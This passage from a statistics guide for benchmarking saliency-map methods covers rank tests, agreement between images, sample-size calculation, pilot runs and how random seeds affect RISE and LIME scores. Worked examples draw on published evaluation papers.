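The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. A paper that proposes one method and compares it with 12 rivals makes 12 comparisons. A benchmark that tests the winner against the runner-up, both chosen from the finished table, implicitly compares all 78 pairs of methods. The lead of 0.04 in the earlier example, at a correlation of 0.8, has a p-value of about 0.003, which is below the Bonferroni threshold for 12 comparisons (0.0042) but above the one for 78 (0.0006). For confidence intervals to hold for all the comparisons at once, the multiplier must rise from 1.96 to about 2.9 for 12 comparisons and 3.4 for 78. Comparisons on other data sets, networks and scores also count if a win on any of them would have been reported.

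### When whole networks or data sets are the units

Testing a thousand images on one ResNet50 can show that method A beats method B on that network, but it gives very little evidence about other networks because the sample contains only one. For a claim about networks or data sets in general, each network or data set counts as one observation, and the number of observations is often ten or twenty.

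The usual tool is the Friedman test, from 1937. On each of $N$ units it ranks the $k$ methods from 1 to $k$, and then averages each method's ranks to get $R_j$. If the methods were equally good, all the averages would lie near the middle rank, $(k+1)/2$. The statistic measures how far they stray from it:

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2 .$$

A large value means that the methods are not all equal, without showing which ones differ. For that, many authors go on to the Nemenyi test, in which two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

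$$\text{CD} = q_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q_\alpha$ comes from a table and grows with the number of methods.

*IFW-BLS* (2026), a machine-learning paper that does not concern saliency, provides numbers for checking the arithmetic. It ranks nine models on 30 data sets. The Friedman statistic is 74.3, which a standard correction turns into 13.0, far above the 5% threshold of 1.98. The reported critical difference is 2.02 places, but the formula gives that value only with the $q_\alpha$ for the 10% level. At 5% it would be 2.19. The proposed model beats one rival, with an average rank of 6.1, by 3.77 places, which exceeds both values, but a reader should recompute the critical difference before trusting a closer result.

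In saliency research the units are fewer and the rankings less stable. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, ranked 14 saliency methods, an edge detector and a random map on 15 combinations of five networks and three data sets. They measured agreement between the 15 rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was 0.24 for deletion, 0.35 for insertion into a black image and 0.43 for insertion into a blurred one. A tau of 0.24 means that two combinations put a random pair of methods in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

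With 16 maps and 15 units, the critical difference is about 6 places out of a possible 15. This figure is too low because the Friedman test assumes that the units are independent, and five networks that share a data set are not.

Another weakness of the Nemenyi test is that its result for methods A and B depends on which other methods are in the table. Suppose A finishes one place ahead of B on six data sets and one place behind on four. A's average rank is then better by 0.2. If three more methods are added, and they land between A and B only on the four data sets where B wins, B finishes four places ahead on each of those. B's average rank is now better by 1.0, although neither method's scores have changed. For a claim about two particular methods, a paired test on just those two, with Holm's correction, avoids this problem.

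### Agreement between images: Krippendorff's alpha

The spread of the paired differences already hints that a method can have the better mean and still lose on many images. With more than two methods, we can ask how far the images agree on the whole ranking. Krippendorff's alpha, originally a measure of agreement between human raters, puts a number on this. Each image plays the part of a rater who ranks the methods:

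| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The formula is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For $D_o$, we take each method, compare its ranks on every pair of images and square the differences. Method A's ranks of 1, 1 and 2 give squared differences of 0, 1 and 1. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 4 for method B, and 1, 0 and 1 for method C. These nine values add up to 10, so $D_o$ is 10/9, or 1.11. For $D_e$, we pool all nine ranks and compare every pair, regardless of method. The 36 squared differences add up to 54, so $D_e$ is 54/36, or 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.11/1.5 = 0.26.

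An alpha of 1 means the methods rank the same on every image, 0 means the rankings look random, and a negative value means they disagree more than chance would produce. With many images and no ties, alpha nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of images. If the methods ranked the same on image 2 as on image 1, alpha would be 0.70. Method A comes first on two of the three images and has the best average rank in both versions.

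Tomsett and colleagues brought this measure into saliency research. They trained one small convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then applied four saliency methods to all 10,000 test images: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the network layer by layer) and a version of SHAP built on DeepLIFT. Their baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the network.

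Tomsett and colleagues scored the maps in three ways. Two used the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), changing one pixel at a time, up to 100 of the 1,024. The first removed the most relevant pixels first, so higher is better, and the second removed the least relevant first, so lower is better. The third score, "faithfulness", is the correlation between a pixel's value in the map and the drop in the output when that pixel alone changes, computed on 100 randomly chosen pixels. They calculated each score twice, once setting removed pixels to the data set's mean colour and once to random colours.

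With 10,000 images, the 95% intervals for the mean AOPC scores were so tight that they barely show in the plots. The image-level scores nevertheless varied widely, and the alphas, with AOPC taken at 100 pixels, were low:

| Score | Five maps, mean colour | Five maps, random colours | Without edge detector, mean colour | Without edge detector, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
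| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. Part of that value comes from the edge detector, which gets the same rank on most images and so raises alpha. Like average ranks, alpha depends on which methods are compared. Two nearly equal methods lower it because they swap ranks at random, while one very poor method raises it. Alpha also depends on the length of the run. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, using the mean colour, it rose from 0.29 at 20 pixels to 0.48 at 100.

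The mean rankings also changed with the settings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradients times input ranked highest if the mean colour replaced them, and SHAP ranked highest if random colours did. Deep Taylor decomposition and plain gradients were indistinguishable in one version, but plain gradients ranked clearly higher in the other. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods on ImageNet was just as sensitive to the replacement value.

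The ranking reversed when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition then scored best and gradients times input scored worst, for both replacement values. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this happened because edge-like maps give low values to large patches of even colour, and painting such a patch in the mean colour removes little information that the network relies on. If an edge detector can score best on a test, a good score is poor evidence that a map is faithful to a network. Including the edge detector as a baseline exposed this problem, which testing more images would not have done.

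These results all come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration of what can go wrong. Their AOPC also stops after a tenth of the pixels, so the alphas may not apply to deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet.

Fresz and colleagues later found much higher agreement with their mosaics. They computed alpha for the share of a map's positive weight that falls on the right photographs, using eight methods and 10,000 ImageNet mosaics. Alpha was 0.71 for ResNet50 and 0.56 for VGG11. On the cats and sports cars it reached 0.88 for ResNet50, and on the two dog breeds it fell to 0.25. Agreement between images therefore depends on the score, the network, the images and the pool of methods, and researchers have to measure it again when any of these changes.

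Even a high alpha is not always a good sign. The highest value in the study, 0.98, came from the dog breeds, where the networks were expected to have the most trouble telling the classes apart. The score is the share of the weight on the target photographs that is positive. B-cos, one of the four methods compared, produces almost no negative values, so its score must be close to 1 on nearly any mosaic, whether its map is right or wrong. The images probably agree so well because the methods differ consistently in how often they produce negative values, which has little to do with which map is more faithful. B-cos also needs its own specially trained network, so using the same images does not make its comparison with the other methods fair.

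### Better on average or better on the next image

Tomsett and colleagues conclude from the low alphas that mean scores are an unreliable guide to how methods will do on future images. This is true of a single image, but not of the average of the next 10,000, because their tight intervals show that another large sample from the same source would give nearly the same means if the settings stayed the same.

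For faithfulness, without the edge detector and with the mean colour, alpha is 0.04, so the rankings on different images barely agree. For rankings without ties, the Friedman statistic over images is about $(k-1)(1 + \alpha(N-1))$. With four methods and 10,000 images, that is roughly 1,200, far above the 7.8 needed for significance. The differences in average rank are therefore real beyond reasonable doubt, but they are nearly useless for predicting which method will do best on a given photograph.

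A method with the higher average AUC can still lose on many images. In the earlier example, A leads B by 0.04 on average, and the differences have an SD of 0.13. If the differences are normally distributed, A wins on 62% of the images and B on 38%. With 10,000 images instead of 100, the same lead would be 31 SEs instead of 3, but A would still win on only 62% of the images.

The claim that one method is better on average requires the interval for the mean paired difference to exclude zero, and preferably also differences too small to matter. This is the right claim for someone choosing one method for a large batch of images who cares about the total score.

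The claim that method A is "better on the next image" requires the share of images on which A scored higher, with a confidence interval. If A won on 62 of 100 images, that interval runs from about 52% to 72%. The claim also requires the range of differences on individual images, since a method that wins often may lose badly when it loses. In the example, 95% of the differences lie between about −0.21 and 0.29, so either method could score much higher on a new image. A radiologist looking at one map of one scan relies on this claim, and a table of means cannot support it, no matter how many images are averaged.

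Deletion and insertion scores don't require a correct map to compare against, so a user can run both methods on a new image and score both maps. This takes a few hundred extra runs of the classifier. The result still depends on the replacement value and the other settings, but the comparison doesn't assume that the new image resembles the average one.

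## Which images to use and how many

A mean score and its confidence interval apply only to images drawn from the same collection in the same way. Anyone planning a comparison should therefore decide what the images are meant to represent before deciding how many to use.

### What the images stand for

A reader can't tell from the claim "RISE beats LIME on ImageNet" which split the images came from, which class the maps explain, whether the authors threw out misclassified images, or how they balanced the classes.

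The images should come from a validation or test split, because networks tend to be more confident on their training images, which raises the start of every deletion curve.

The choice of which class to explain matters when the classifier is wrong. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, explained the true class of every image because their two networks did not always predict the same class. ResNet50 classified 75.6% of the images correctly and VGG16 71.9%, so about a quarter of the maps explain a class that the network did not rank first. Such a class has a probability below 0.5, often far below, so deletion scores for it cannot differ much between methods. If one method leads by 0.04 on the images ResNet50 classified correctly and ties on the rest, its average lead across all images is 0.030.

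*Does Explainability Transfer?* explains the predicted class instead. This matches practice, where nobody knows the true class, but it causes a problem in the pointing game when the prediction is wrong, because the map then explains one class while the box surrounds an object of another.

Keeping only correctly classified images makes the predicted class and the true class the same, but it narrows the claim and changes the mix of classes. The skin-lesion classifier in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) is 91.75% accurate, but it misses 40% of the melanomas and only 4% of the other lesions. The filter would remove those missed melanomas, which are the cases a doctor would most want explained. The filter also depends on the network, so a study of several networks must either use different images for each or keep only the images that all of them classify correctly.

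Class balance can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A leads by 0.06 on a rare class and trails by 0.02 on a common one that makes up 90% of the images. With equal numbers from each class, A leads by 0.02. With the natural mix, it trails by 0.012. Both results are valid, but the first is an average over classes and the second is an average over images. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) takes the same number of images from every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* also does this, with 22 images from each of nine classes, and reports deletion scores by class to check that the result doesn't come from a few favourable classes. ImageNet's validation split has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, but a random draw of 1,000 images misses about 360 classes. Drawing one image per class covers them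 all with the same number of images.

Sometimes the images all come from one class. *GRAPE* (2026), for example, computes insertion and deletion scores on 200 chest X-rays with active tuberculosis. Those scores cover only maps of diseased lungs, so they can't show what the same method highlights in healthy ones.

The formulas for the SE also assume independent images, and frames from one video or scans of one patient are not independent. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), which tests networks that monitor drivers' eyes, points out that images of the same participant are correlated. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the usual correction in 1965. With $m$ images per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between two paired differences from one person, $n$ images are worth only

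$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty drivers with 50 frames each make 1,000 images, but at a correlation of 0.3 they are worth about 64. More drivers would help far more than more frames, and a bootstrap should resample drivers.

### One list of images for every method

Authors should publish the identifier and target class of every test image and run all methods on that list. The sampling seed alone is not enough, because it can select different files on a computer that sorts the folder differently. With the list and the score for each image, anyone can add a method later and compute paired differences.

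Vandersmissen and Oramas say they used a subset of the ImageNet validation set but do not give the subset's size in the text, so readers can't work out a standard error.

Image-level scores also let readers check that every method ran on every image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports using 1,000 images throughout, but in its table of pointing-game scores, all 33 values for three of the eight networks (PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1) end in an even digit. Fifty images would produce this pattern, because each hit would add 0.02. With 1,000 images, odd and even digits should be about equally common, and the chance of all 33 being even would be less than one in eight billion. The cause may be harmless, such as coarse rounding, but the number of images matters because a score of 0.90 has an SE of 0.042 with 50 images and 0.009 with 1,000.

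Images used for tuning should be kept out of the test set. If someone tries ten equally good settings of one method on the test images and keeps the best, its score would be about 1.5 SEs too high on average if the ten errors were independent. With an SE of 0.013, this would give the method a false lead of about 0.02. In practice the errors are correlated, so the bias is smaller, but it is easily avoided by splitting ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into tuning and test sets.

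### Maps that fail

When a saliency map has the same value everywhere, a sorting routine still orders its pixels, often row by row from the top left corner. The deletion score then measures the effect of removing pixels from top to bottom.

Constant maps can be common. In a rerun on 100 images per network, *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports no constant Grad-CAM++ maps for ResNet50, 12 for the transformer ViT-B/16 and 78 for another transformer, MaxViT-S. Dropping the failures on MaxViT-S would mean comparing methods only on the 22 images where Grad-CAM++ works.

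The way failures are scored can change which method wins. Suppose a method has a mean deletion score of 0.10 on those 22 images, another method scores 0.12 on all images, and a random pixel order scores 0.25. The first method wins if its failures are dropped, but if each failure gets the random score instead, its mean rises to 0.217 and it loses badly. The random score is the better default, because a user who gets a blank map has no explanation. Dropping an image for all methods makes sense when the image itself is faulty, for example when the file is corrupt.

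Scores, like maps, can fail. *Beyond aggregate scores* rescales each insertion curve by the gap between the network's output for the intact image and for the starting image. If that gap is only 0.01, dividing by it makes every fluctuation in the curve 100 times larger. The study therefore treats insertion scores as invalid when the gap is below 0.05. It leaves these scores missing and reports the share of images with valid scores, for each network and for all networks together.

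Whichever rule the authors choose, they should write it down before the run, define "constant" numerically in it, and report the number of failures for each method.

### How many images a comparison needs

The number of images needed depends on how much the paired differences vary, the smallest difference of interest, $\delta$, and the power, which is the probability that the test detects a true difference of size $\delta$.

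A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the mean paired difference is more than 1.96 SEs from zero. If the true difference is $\delta$, the mean from a random sample falls around $\delta$ in a bell curve, and 80% of that curve lies above the point 0.84 SEs below its centre. For 80% power, $\delta$ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 SEs. The SE is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the SD of the paired differences, and solving for $n$ gives

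$$n = \frac{7.85\, s_d^2}{\delta^2}.$$

| SD of the paired differences | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 197 | 785 |
| 0.2 | 126 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 0.3 | 283 | 1,767 | 7,065 |

For 90% power, the factor 7.85 becomes 10.5. A Bonferroni correction for several comparisons also raises the factor. At 80% power, it becomes 13.7 for 12 comparisons and 18.1 for 78, which increases the number of images needed in the middle of the table from 785 to about 1,370 and 1,810, respectively.

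A run of this size is useful even if it doesn't show which method is better. Its 95% interval extends about 0.7δ to either side of the measured difference, so a measured difference near zero rules out a true difference of δ in either direction.

Published tables can give a rough idea of the SD. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) scored 12 methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation images and printed a "±" value beside every mean. For ResNet50, this value is 0.004 for the deletion scores of both RISE and Grad-CAM++, and 0.010 for their insertion scores. If these are SEs, multiplying by √1,000 gives SDs over images of about 0.13 and 0.32. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, their paired differences have the same SDs. Detecting a gap of 0.01 then takes about 1,260 images for deletion but 7,850 for insertion.

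The combined score in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, insertion minus deletion, seems to vary even more. With 1,000 images and ResNet50, the proposed method leads RISE by 0.039, the only faithfulness comparison the paper leaves out of its claim of p < 0.001. A paired t-test would give p above 0.001 only if the SD of the differences were above about 0.37. This is a rough guide because the paper used a Wilcoxon test, but with an SD that large, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 2,700 images.

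Sometimes the aim is to measure one method's mean, for instance as a reference value for later work. The half-width $h$ of the 95% interval then fixes the number of images:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\, s}{h}\right)^2.$$

With an SD of 0.25 over images and a half-width of 0.01, this gives 49², or about 2,400 images.

### Running a pilot

When no published SD fits, a pilot run can supply one:

1. Draw 50 to 100 images from the same collection as the final sample, and run all methods on them.
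2. Compute the SD of the paired differences for each comparison of interest, and keep the largest.
3. Raise it to allow for its own uncertainty.
4. Compute $n$ from the raised SD and from a $\delta$ chosen on practical grounds.
5. Run the comparison on $n$ fresh images.

Suppose 50 pilot images give an SD of 0.18, and the smallest difference of interest is 0.02. The formula gives 636 images. But if the differences follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the SD is 0.15 to 0.22, which corresponds to about 440 to 990 images. Using the measured SD makes the final run too small about half of the time. In 1995 the statistician R. H. Browne recommended using the upper end of a one-sided interval instead. An 80% limit raises the SD by about 10% with 50 pilot images and 7% with 100. In the example, the SD becomes 0.198 and the number of images about 770.

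Because a pilot is a small sample, it can miss rare, extreme images and underestimate the SD. The SD is therefore worth checking again after the final run.

The pilot's mean difference should not be used as δ. With 50 images and an SD of 0.18, its SE is 0.025, so a true difference of 0.02 could easily appear as 0.05 or zero. The final images should be new because people also use pilots to fix bugs and choose settings. Reusing the pilot images would do little harm if people had looked only at the SD, but outsiders can't verify that.

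### When a ranking stops changing

After a run, repeated subsampling shows how much the ranking depends on the number of images. The classifier doesn't have to run again:

1. Take the table of image-level scores and note the ranking over all images.
2. Draw 50 rows at random, keeping each image's scores together, and rank the methods on them.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and record how often each pair of methods keeps its order and how often the whole ranking survives.
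4. Do the same for 100, 200, 500 and more rows, and plot the shares against the number of images.

How often a sample ranks two methods correctly depends heavily on how close their scores are. With an SD of 0.2 and a true gap of 0.02, the order is correct in 84% of samples of 100 images and 99% of samples of 500. With a gap of 0.005, it is correct in only 60% and 71%.

The clearest published curves of ranking stability against sample size come from other kinds of benchmark. *PubTables-v2* (2025) ranks models that extract tables from documents, using 7,680 test pages. In subsamples of 63 pages, about 90% of all pairs of models keep their order, but adjacent models do so only 67% of the time, and the complete ranking survives in fewer than 1% of the draws. At 4,000 pages, the complete ranking still survives in only 33% of draws, and this overstates its stability because each subsample contains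 more than half of the pages that produced the reference ranking. *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024), which compares medical segmentation models, also reports steadier ranks with 743 or 5,160 test cases than with 59, and the models in the middle move more than those at the top and bottom.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses language models instead of people to rate explanations. Resamples of 100 items preserve 93.4% of the pairwise orders on average, and resamples of 300 preserve 96.7%. The paper concludes that 100 items is a practical number to start with. That is enough to identify the clearly weak methods, but ten methods form 45 pairs, and preserving 93.4% of them leaves about three reversed, most likely the close ones that readers care about. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) uses the bootstrap to count how often a combination of explanation method and ground truth stays within the top two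 ranks, which is a better statistic when only the winner matters.

A saliency comparison will probably need more images if it ranks methods on small objects or rare diseases as well as overall. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as companions, finds a similar effect. 200 of its 496 English items reproduce the overall ranking almost perfectly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.987, but it takes at least 300 to rank the chatbots on one ability that matters in only about a fifth of the conversations.

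A stable curve does not prove that the ranking is correct. As the subsample grows towards the full set, the two share more images, so their rankings must come to agree even if the full set is too small. Splitting the images at random into two halves and comparing their rankings avoids this overlap.

### Why a lead is a bad reason to stop

Suppose a researcher tests two methods on 100 images at a time and stops as soon as the new method is ahead. If the methods are equally good, the new one will be ahead at one or more of the first ten checks 82% of the time. The researcher may never notice a problem, because adding more images seems careful.

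Requiring a statistically significant lead reduces the bias but does not remove it. In 1969, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how often repeated tests at the 5% level find a difference when none exists. The rate is 8% with two tests on the accumulating data, 14% with five and 19% with ten.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of images and test once. If stopping early would save a lot of computing, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method lets researchers test a fixed number of times as images are added, using a stricter significance threshold. For five equally spaced tests, a threshold of p < 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Researchers can also add images until the interval for the mean difference is narrow enough, regardless of which saliency method is ahead. This causes little bias if they choose the width in advance and the differences are not too skewed.

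### Sample sizes in published comparisons

Published comparisons use anywhere from 50 images to a whole test set. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023) uses 50 of its 5,000 held-out test images. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) runs its insertion and deletion tests on 500 images. The last column below gives the smallest gap detectable with 80% power at each sample size, assuming the paired differences have an SD of 0.2. The studies use different scores, so this column compares only their sample sizes.

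| Study | Year | Images | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* | 2023 | 50 | 0.079 |
| Bodria et al. | 2023 | 100 per data set | 0.056 |
| *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* | 2023 | At least 100 per data set | 0.056 or less |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* | 2026 | 198 per seed | 0.040 |
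| *GRAPE* | 2026 | 200 | 0.040 |
| *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* | 2025 | 500 | 0.025 |
| *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* | 2025 | 500 | 0.025 |
| Novello and colleagues | 2022 | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* | 2026 | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| *Does Explainability Transfer?* | 2026 | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| Tomsett and colleagues | 2020 | 10,000 | 0.006 |
| Fresz and colleagues | 2024 | 10,000 mosaics | 0.006 |

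Sample sizes have not grown over time. When papers explain their sample size, the explanation has little to do with the size of the difference between methods that they need to detect. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability* uses the smallest equal number of images per class that gives at least 100 in total, which means 15 for each of seven classes in one data set and one for each of 200 bird species in another. The reason for the minimum of 100 is unclear. *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses the same 1,000 images throughout to remove sampling variation between methods and networks, but this doesn't explain why the sample has 1,000 images.

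*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* argues that its 500 images are enough because the resulting confidence intervals are narrow enough to separate the methods. That is a sensible check, but the paper also describes the images as "strategically selected", and a confidence interval measures the uncertainty from random sampling. If someone picked the images for a purpose, the interval can be narrow even though the sample's mean differs from that of the full collection.

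### Computing cost and the full validation set

Perturbation methods are slow, which limits how many images are practical. Novello and colleagues measured 8.4 seconds per map for RISE on ResNet50, 6.5 for LIME and 0.13 for Grad-CAM++. At that speed, RISE needs under two hours for 785 images, a little over seven for 3,140 and nearly five days for ImageNet's 50,000. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports only 0.67 seconds for RISE, averaged over its networks, but 11 seconds for occlusion, which slides a patch across the image. Times depend heavily on the hardware and the number of masks, so they are best measured in the pilot.

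For fast methods, scoring the maps takes longer than making them. Together, a deletion curve and an insertion curve with 224 steps each take about 450 classifier runs per image. On a machine that classifies 1,000 images per second, scoring one method on 50,000 images therefore takes over six hours. Researchers can run the fast methods on all the images and the slow ones on a random subset, as long as each paired comparison uses only images that both methods were run on.

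The full validation set is worth using when the gaps that matter are below about 0.005, when rare failures matter, or when others will use the scores as a reference for years. It is unnecessary for choosing between two methods that differ by 0.05. Even the full set has only 50 images per class, which is too few to detect gaps smaller than about 0.08 within a class if the SD is 0.2.

If every image in a set is scored, the choice of images adds no uncertainty to a claim about that set. A claim about new photographs of the same kind still needs an SE, but with 50,000 images and an SD of 0.2 it is only 0.0009. Scoring every image does not remove the randomness of the methods or the effect of their settings, and it does not show whether the results hold for other data sets and networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested eight methods with six network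 architectures on four data sets and found that the rankings could differ between experimental settings.

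## Random seeds: where they enter and how to report them

Running the same comparison twice on the same images can give different results, because several steps draw random numbers. A note such as "averaged over three seeds" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which step the seed controls.

### Four kinds of seed

| Seed | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Image seed | Which images enter the sample |
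| Method seed | RISE's masks, LIME's samples, the noise in SmoothGrad |
| Metric seed | Random replacement colours, random subsets of pixels, the order of tied pixels |
| Training seed | The network's starting weights, the order of the training images, dropout |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image, so it has a method seed, which sets the noise. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with a fixed starting image have no method seed.

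Many scripts set one global seed, so changing it changes every random step at once. A global seed also makes the results depend on the order in which the script runs its steps. If someone adds a method before RISE, RISE gets different masks. Using a separate generator for each purpose avoids this.

The metric seed should be the same for all methods on one image, so that no method scores higher just because of its random replacement colours, and should differ between images, so that the effect of any one draw averages out. The choice of seed can change scores considerably. The faithfulness score that Tomsett and colleagues used is a correlation over 100 random pixels. If the true correlation is near zero, a new set of 100 pixels would typically shift the score by about 0.1, which may explain part of the low agreement between images that they found.

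Fixing every seed does not guarantee identical results, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treated this numerical noise as a separate source of variation and measured it with 200 training runs that all used the same seeds.

### How chance enters a RISE or LIME map

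RISE starts each mask as a 7 × 7 grid whose cells are 1 or 0 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than image size and crops it at a random offset. There are 2⁴⁹ such grids, about 560 trillion, and Petsiuk and colleagues sampled 4,000 of them for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The value of pixel $\lambda$ in the map is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

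where $M_i$ is the $i$-th mask, $I \odot M_i$ the masked image, $f$ the class probability and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ the average mask value, here 0.5.

If the classifier returned 0.4 for every masked image, the correct map would be flat. But each mask contributes 0.8 to a pixel's average if it shows the pixel and 0 if it hides it, so the terms have an SD of 0.4. The pixel's value then has an SD of 0.4/√8,000, or 0.0045, with 8,000 masks and 0.0063 with 4,000. (The smooth edges of real masks reduce this somewhat.) Halving the noise takes four times as many masks. The noise appears as blotches because the grid cells are 32 pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels share most of it. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute some of the background noise in their failure cases to sampling.

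LIME randomly chooses which patches to hide in each sample. If each patch is visible half of the time and the predictions of LIME's linear model differ from the classifier's probabilities by 0.2 on average, the weight of a patch has an SD of about 2 × 0.2/√N. With the 1,000 samples that Petsiuk and colleagues used for LIME, this is 0.013. Two patches whose true weights differ by 0.01 are therefore ranked in the wrong order in nearly 30% of runs. An image of 224 × 224 pixels cut into 50 patches has about 1,000 pixels per patch, so one such swap moves about 2,000 pixels in the deletion order.

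Using too few masks or samples makes the map noisy. This makes the score vary and also worsens its mean, because a noisy order is on average a worse order. Repeating the run doesn't correct the worse mean. For the same reason, people who repeat a run should average the scores and not the maps. Averaging five maps from 8,000 masks each gives a map from 40,000 masks, which is a different method and takes more compute.

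### The variance of a reported mean

Suppose a researcher scores $n$ images, makes $R$ maps per image with fresh method seeds, and does this on $T$ trained models, using the same images each time. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{nRT} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{T}.$$

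Here $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ is the SD over images, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the SD of one image's score over method seeds, and $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is the SD of the overall mean over trained models. The formula is an approximation. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the variances they measured separately for each source of randomness in training do not add up to the total variance.

With 1,000 images, one run and one model, an image SD of 0.25 contributes 0.25/√1,000, or 0.0079, to the uncertainty of the mean. A seed SD of 0.02 contributes 0.0006. If a researcher reruns RISE several times on the same images and reports the SD of the means, the reported figure is ± 0.0006. That is about a twelfth of the uncertainty from the choice of images, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about whether one method's lead would hold on a new sample.

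If each image gets its own masks, the ordinary SE from a single run already includes variation from the method seed, because the SD of the scores reflects differences in both images and masks. Generalizing to new images therefore doesn't require rerunning RISE. When another map takes the same compute for an old image as for a new one, it is better to add a new image, because this reduces both of the first two terms.

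The method seed matters more in a close paired comparison. The paired differences between two variants of RISE may have an SD over images of only 0.03, because pairing removes most of the image effect. If each variant draws its own masks and has a seed SD of 0.02, the differences have a seed SD of 0.028, which is nearly as large as the SD over images. Using the same masks for both variants on each image can remove part of this seed noise.

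Using more images does not reduce the last term. If $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is 0.016, a comparison on one trained model has an uncertainty of 0.016 when its result is applied to other training runs of the same network, whether it uses 1,000 images or a million.

### One set of masks for all images

The division by $n$ in the seed term assumes fresh masks for every image. Some programs reuse one set, which saves time, but then the errors are correlated. A set that happens to show the centre of the image more often than the corners ranks the centre too high in every map, and this helps on most photographs because the subject tends to be there. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the seed errors on two images, the seed part of the variance becomes

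$$\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With a seed SD of 0.02, 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.1 between images, the seed error of the mean is 0.0064, ten times its value when each image gets fresh masks. Using a million images would only reduce it to 0.0063. Bouthillier and colleagues derive the same formula for repeated trainings that share a random choice.

Implementations differ in whether they share masks between images. The RISE function in Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* defaults to 8,000 masks and a seed of 0. A user who keeps the default seed presumably gets the same masks for every image of a given size. Rerunning the script would also reproduce them, and the resulting SD of zero across runs would look like perfect stability. vision-explanation-methods' *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise*,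 a version of RISE for object detectors, draws new masks in each call.

Petsiuk and colleagues do not say whether the images shared masks or each had its own. If each of the 50,000 validation images had its own masks, the SD of 0.0025 over runs for VGG16 would require a per-image SD of 0.56 across seeds, but scores with a mean of 0.098 cannot have an SD above 0.30. Three runs give a poor estimate of an SD, but even half the reported value would require a per-image SD of 0.28, close to that maximum. So either the images shared masks or the runs covered far fewer than 50,000 images.

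Researchers can tell whether any program reuses the same masks across images by printing the first mask for two images. To give each image its own masks and keep the run reproducible, they can compute the method seed from the run number and the image's identifier. If the images have to share masks, researchers should repeat the run with several sets of masks and treat each set as one observation.

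### What three runs can show

Three is the usual number of runs, and it is very small. The table assumes that the means of the runs follow a bell curve:

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean, in measured SDs | True SD, as a multiple of the measured SD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | ± 2.5 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | ± 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
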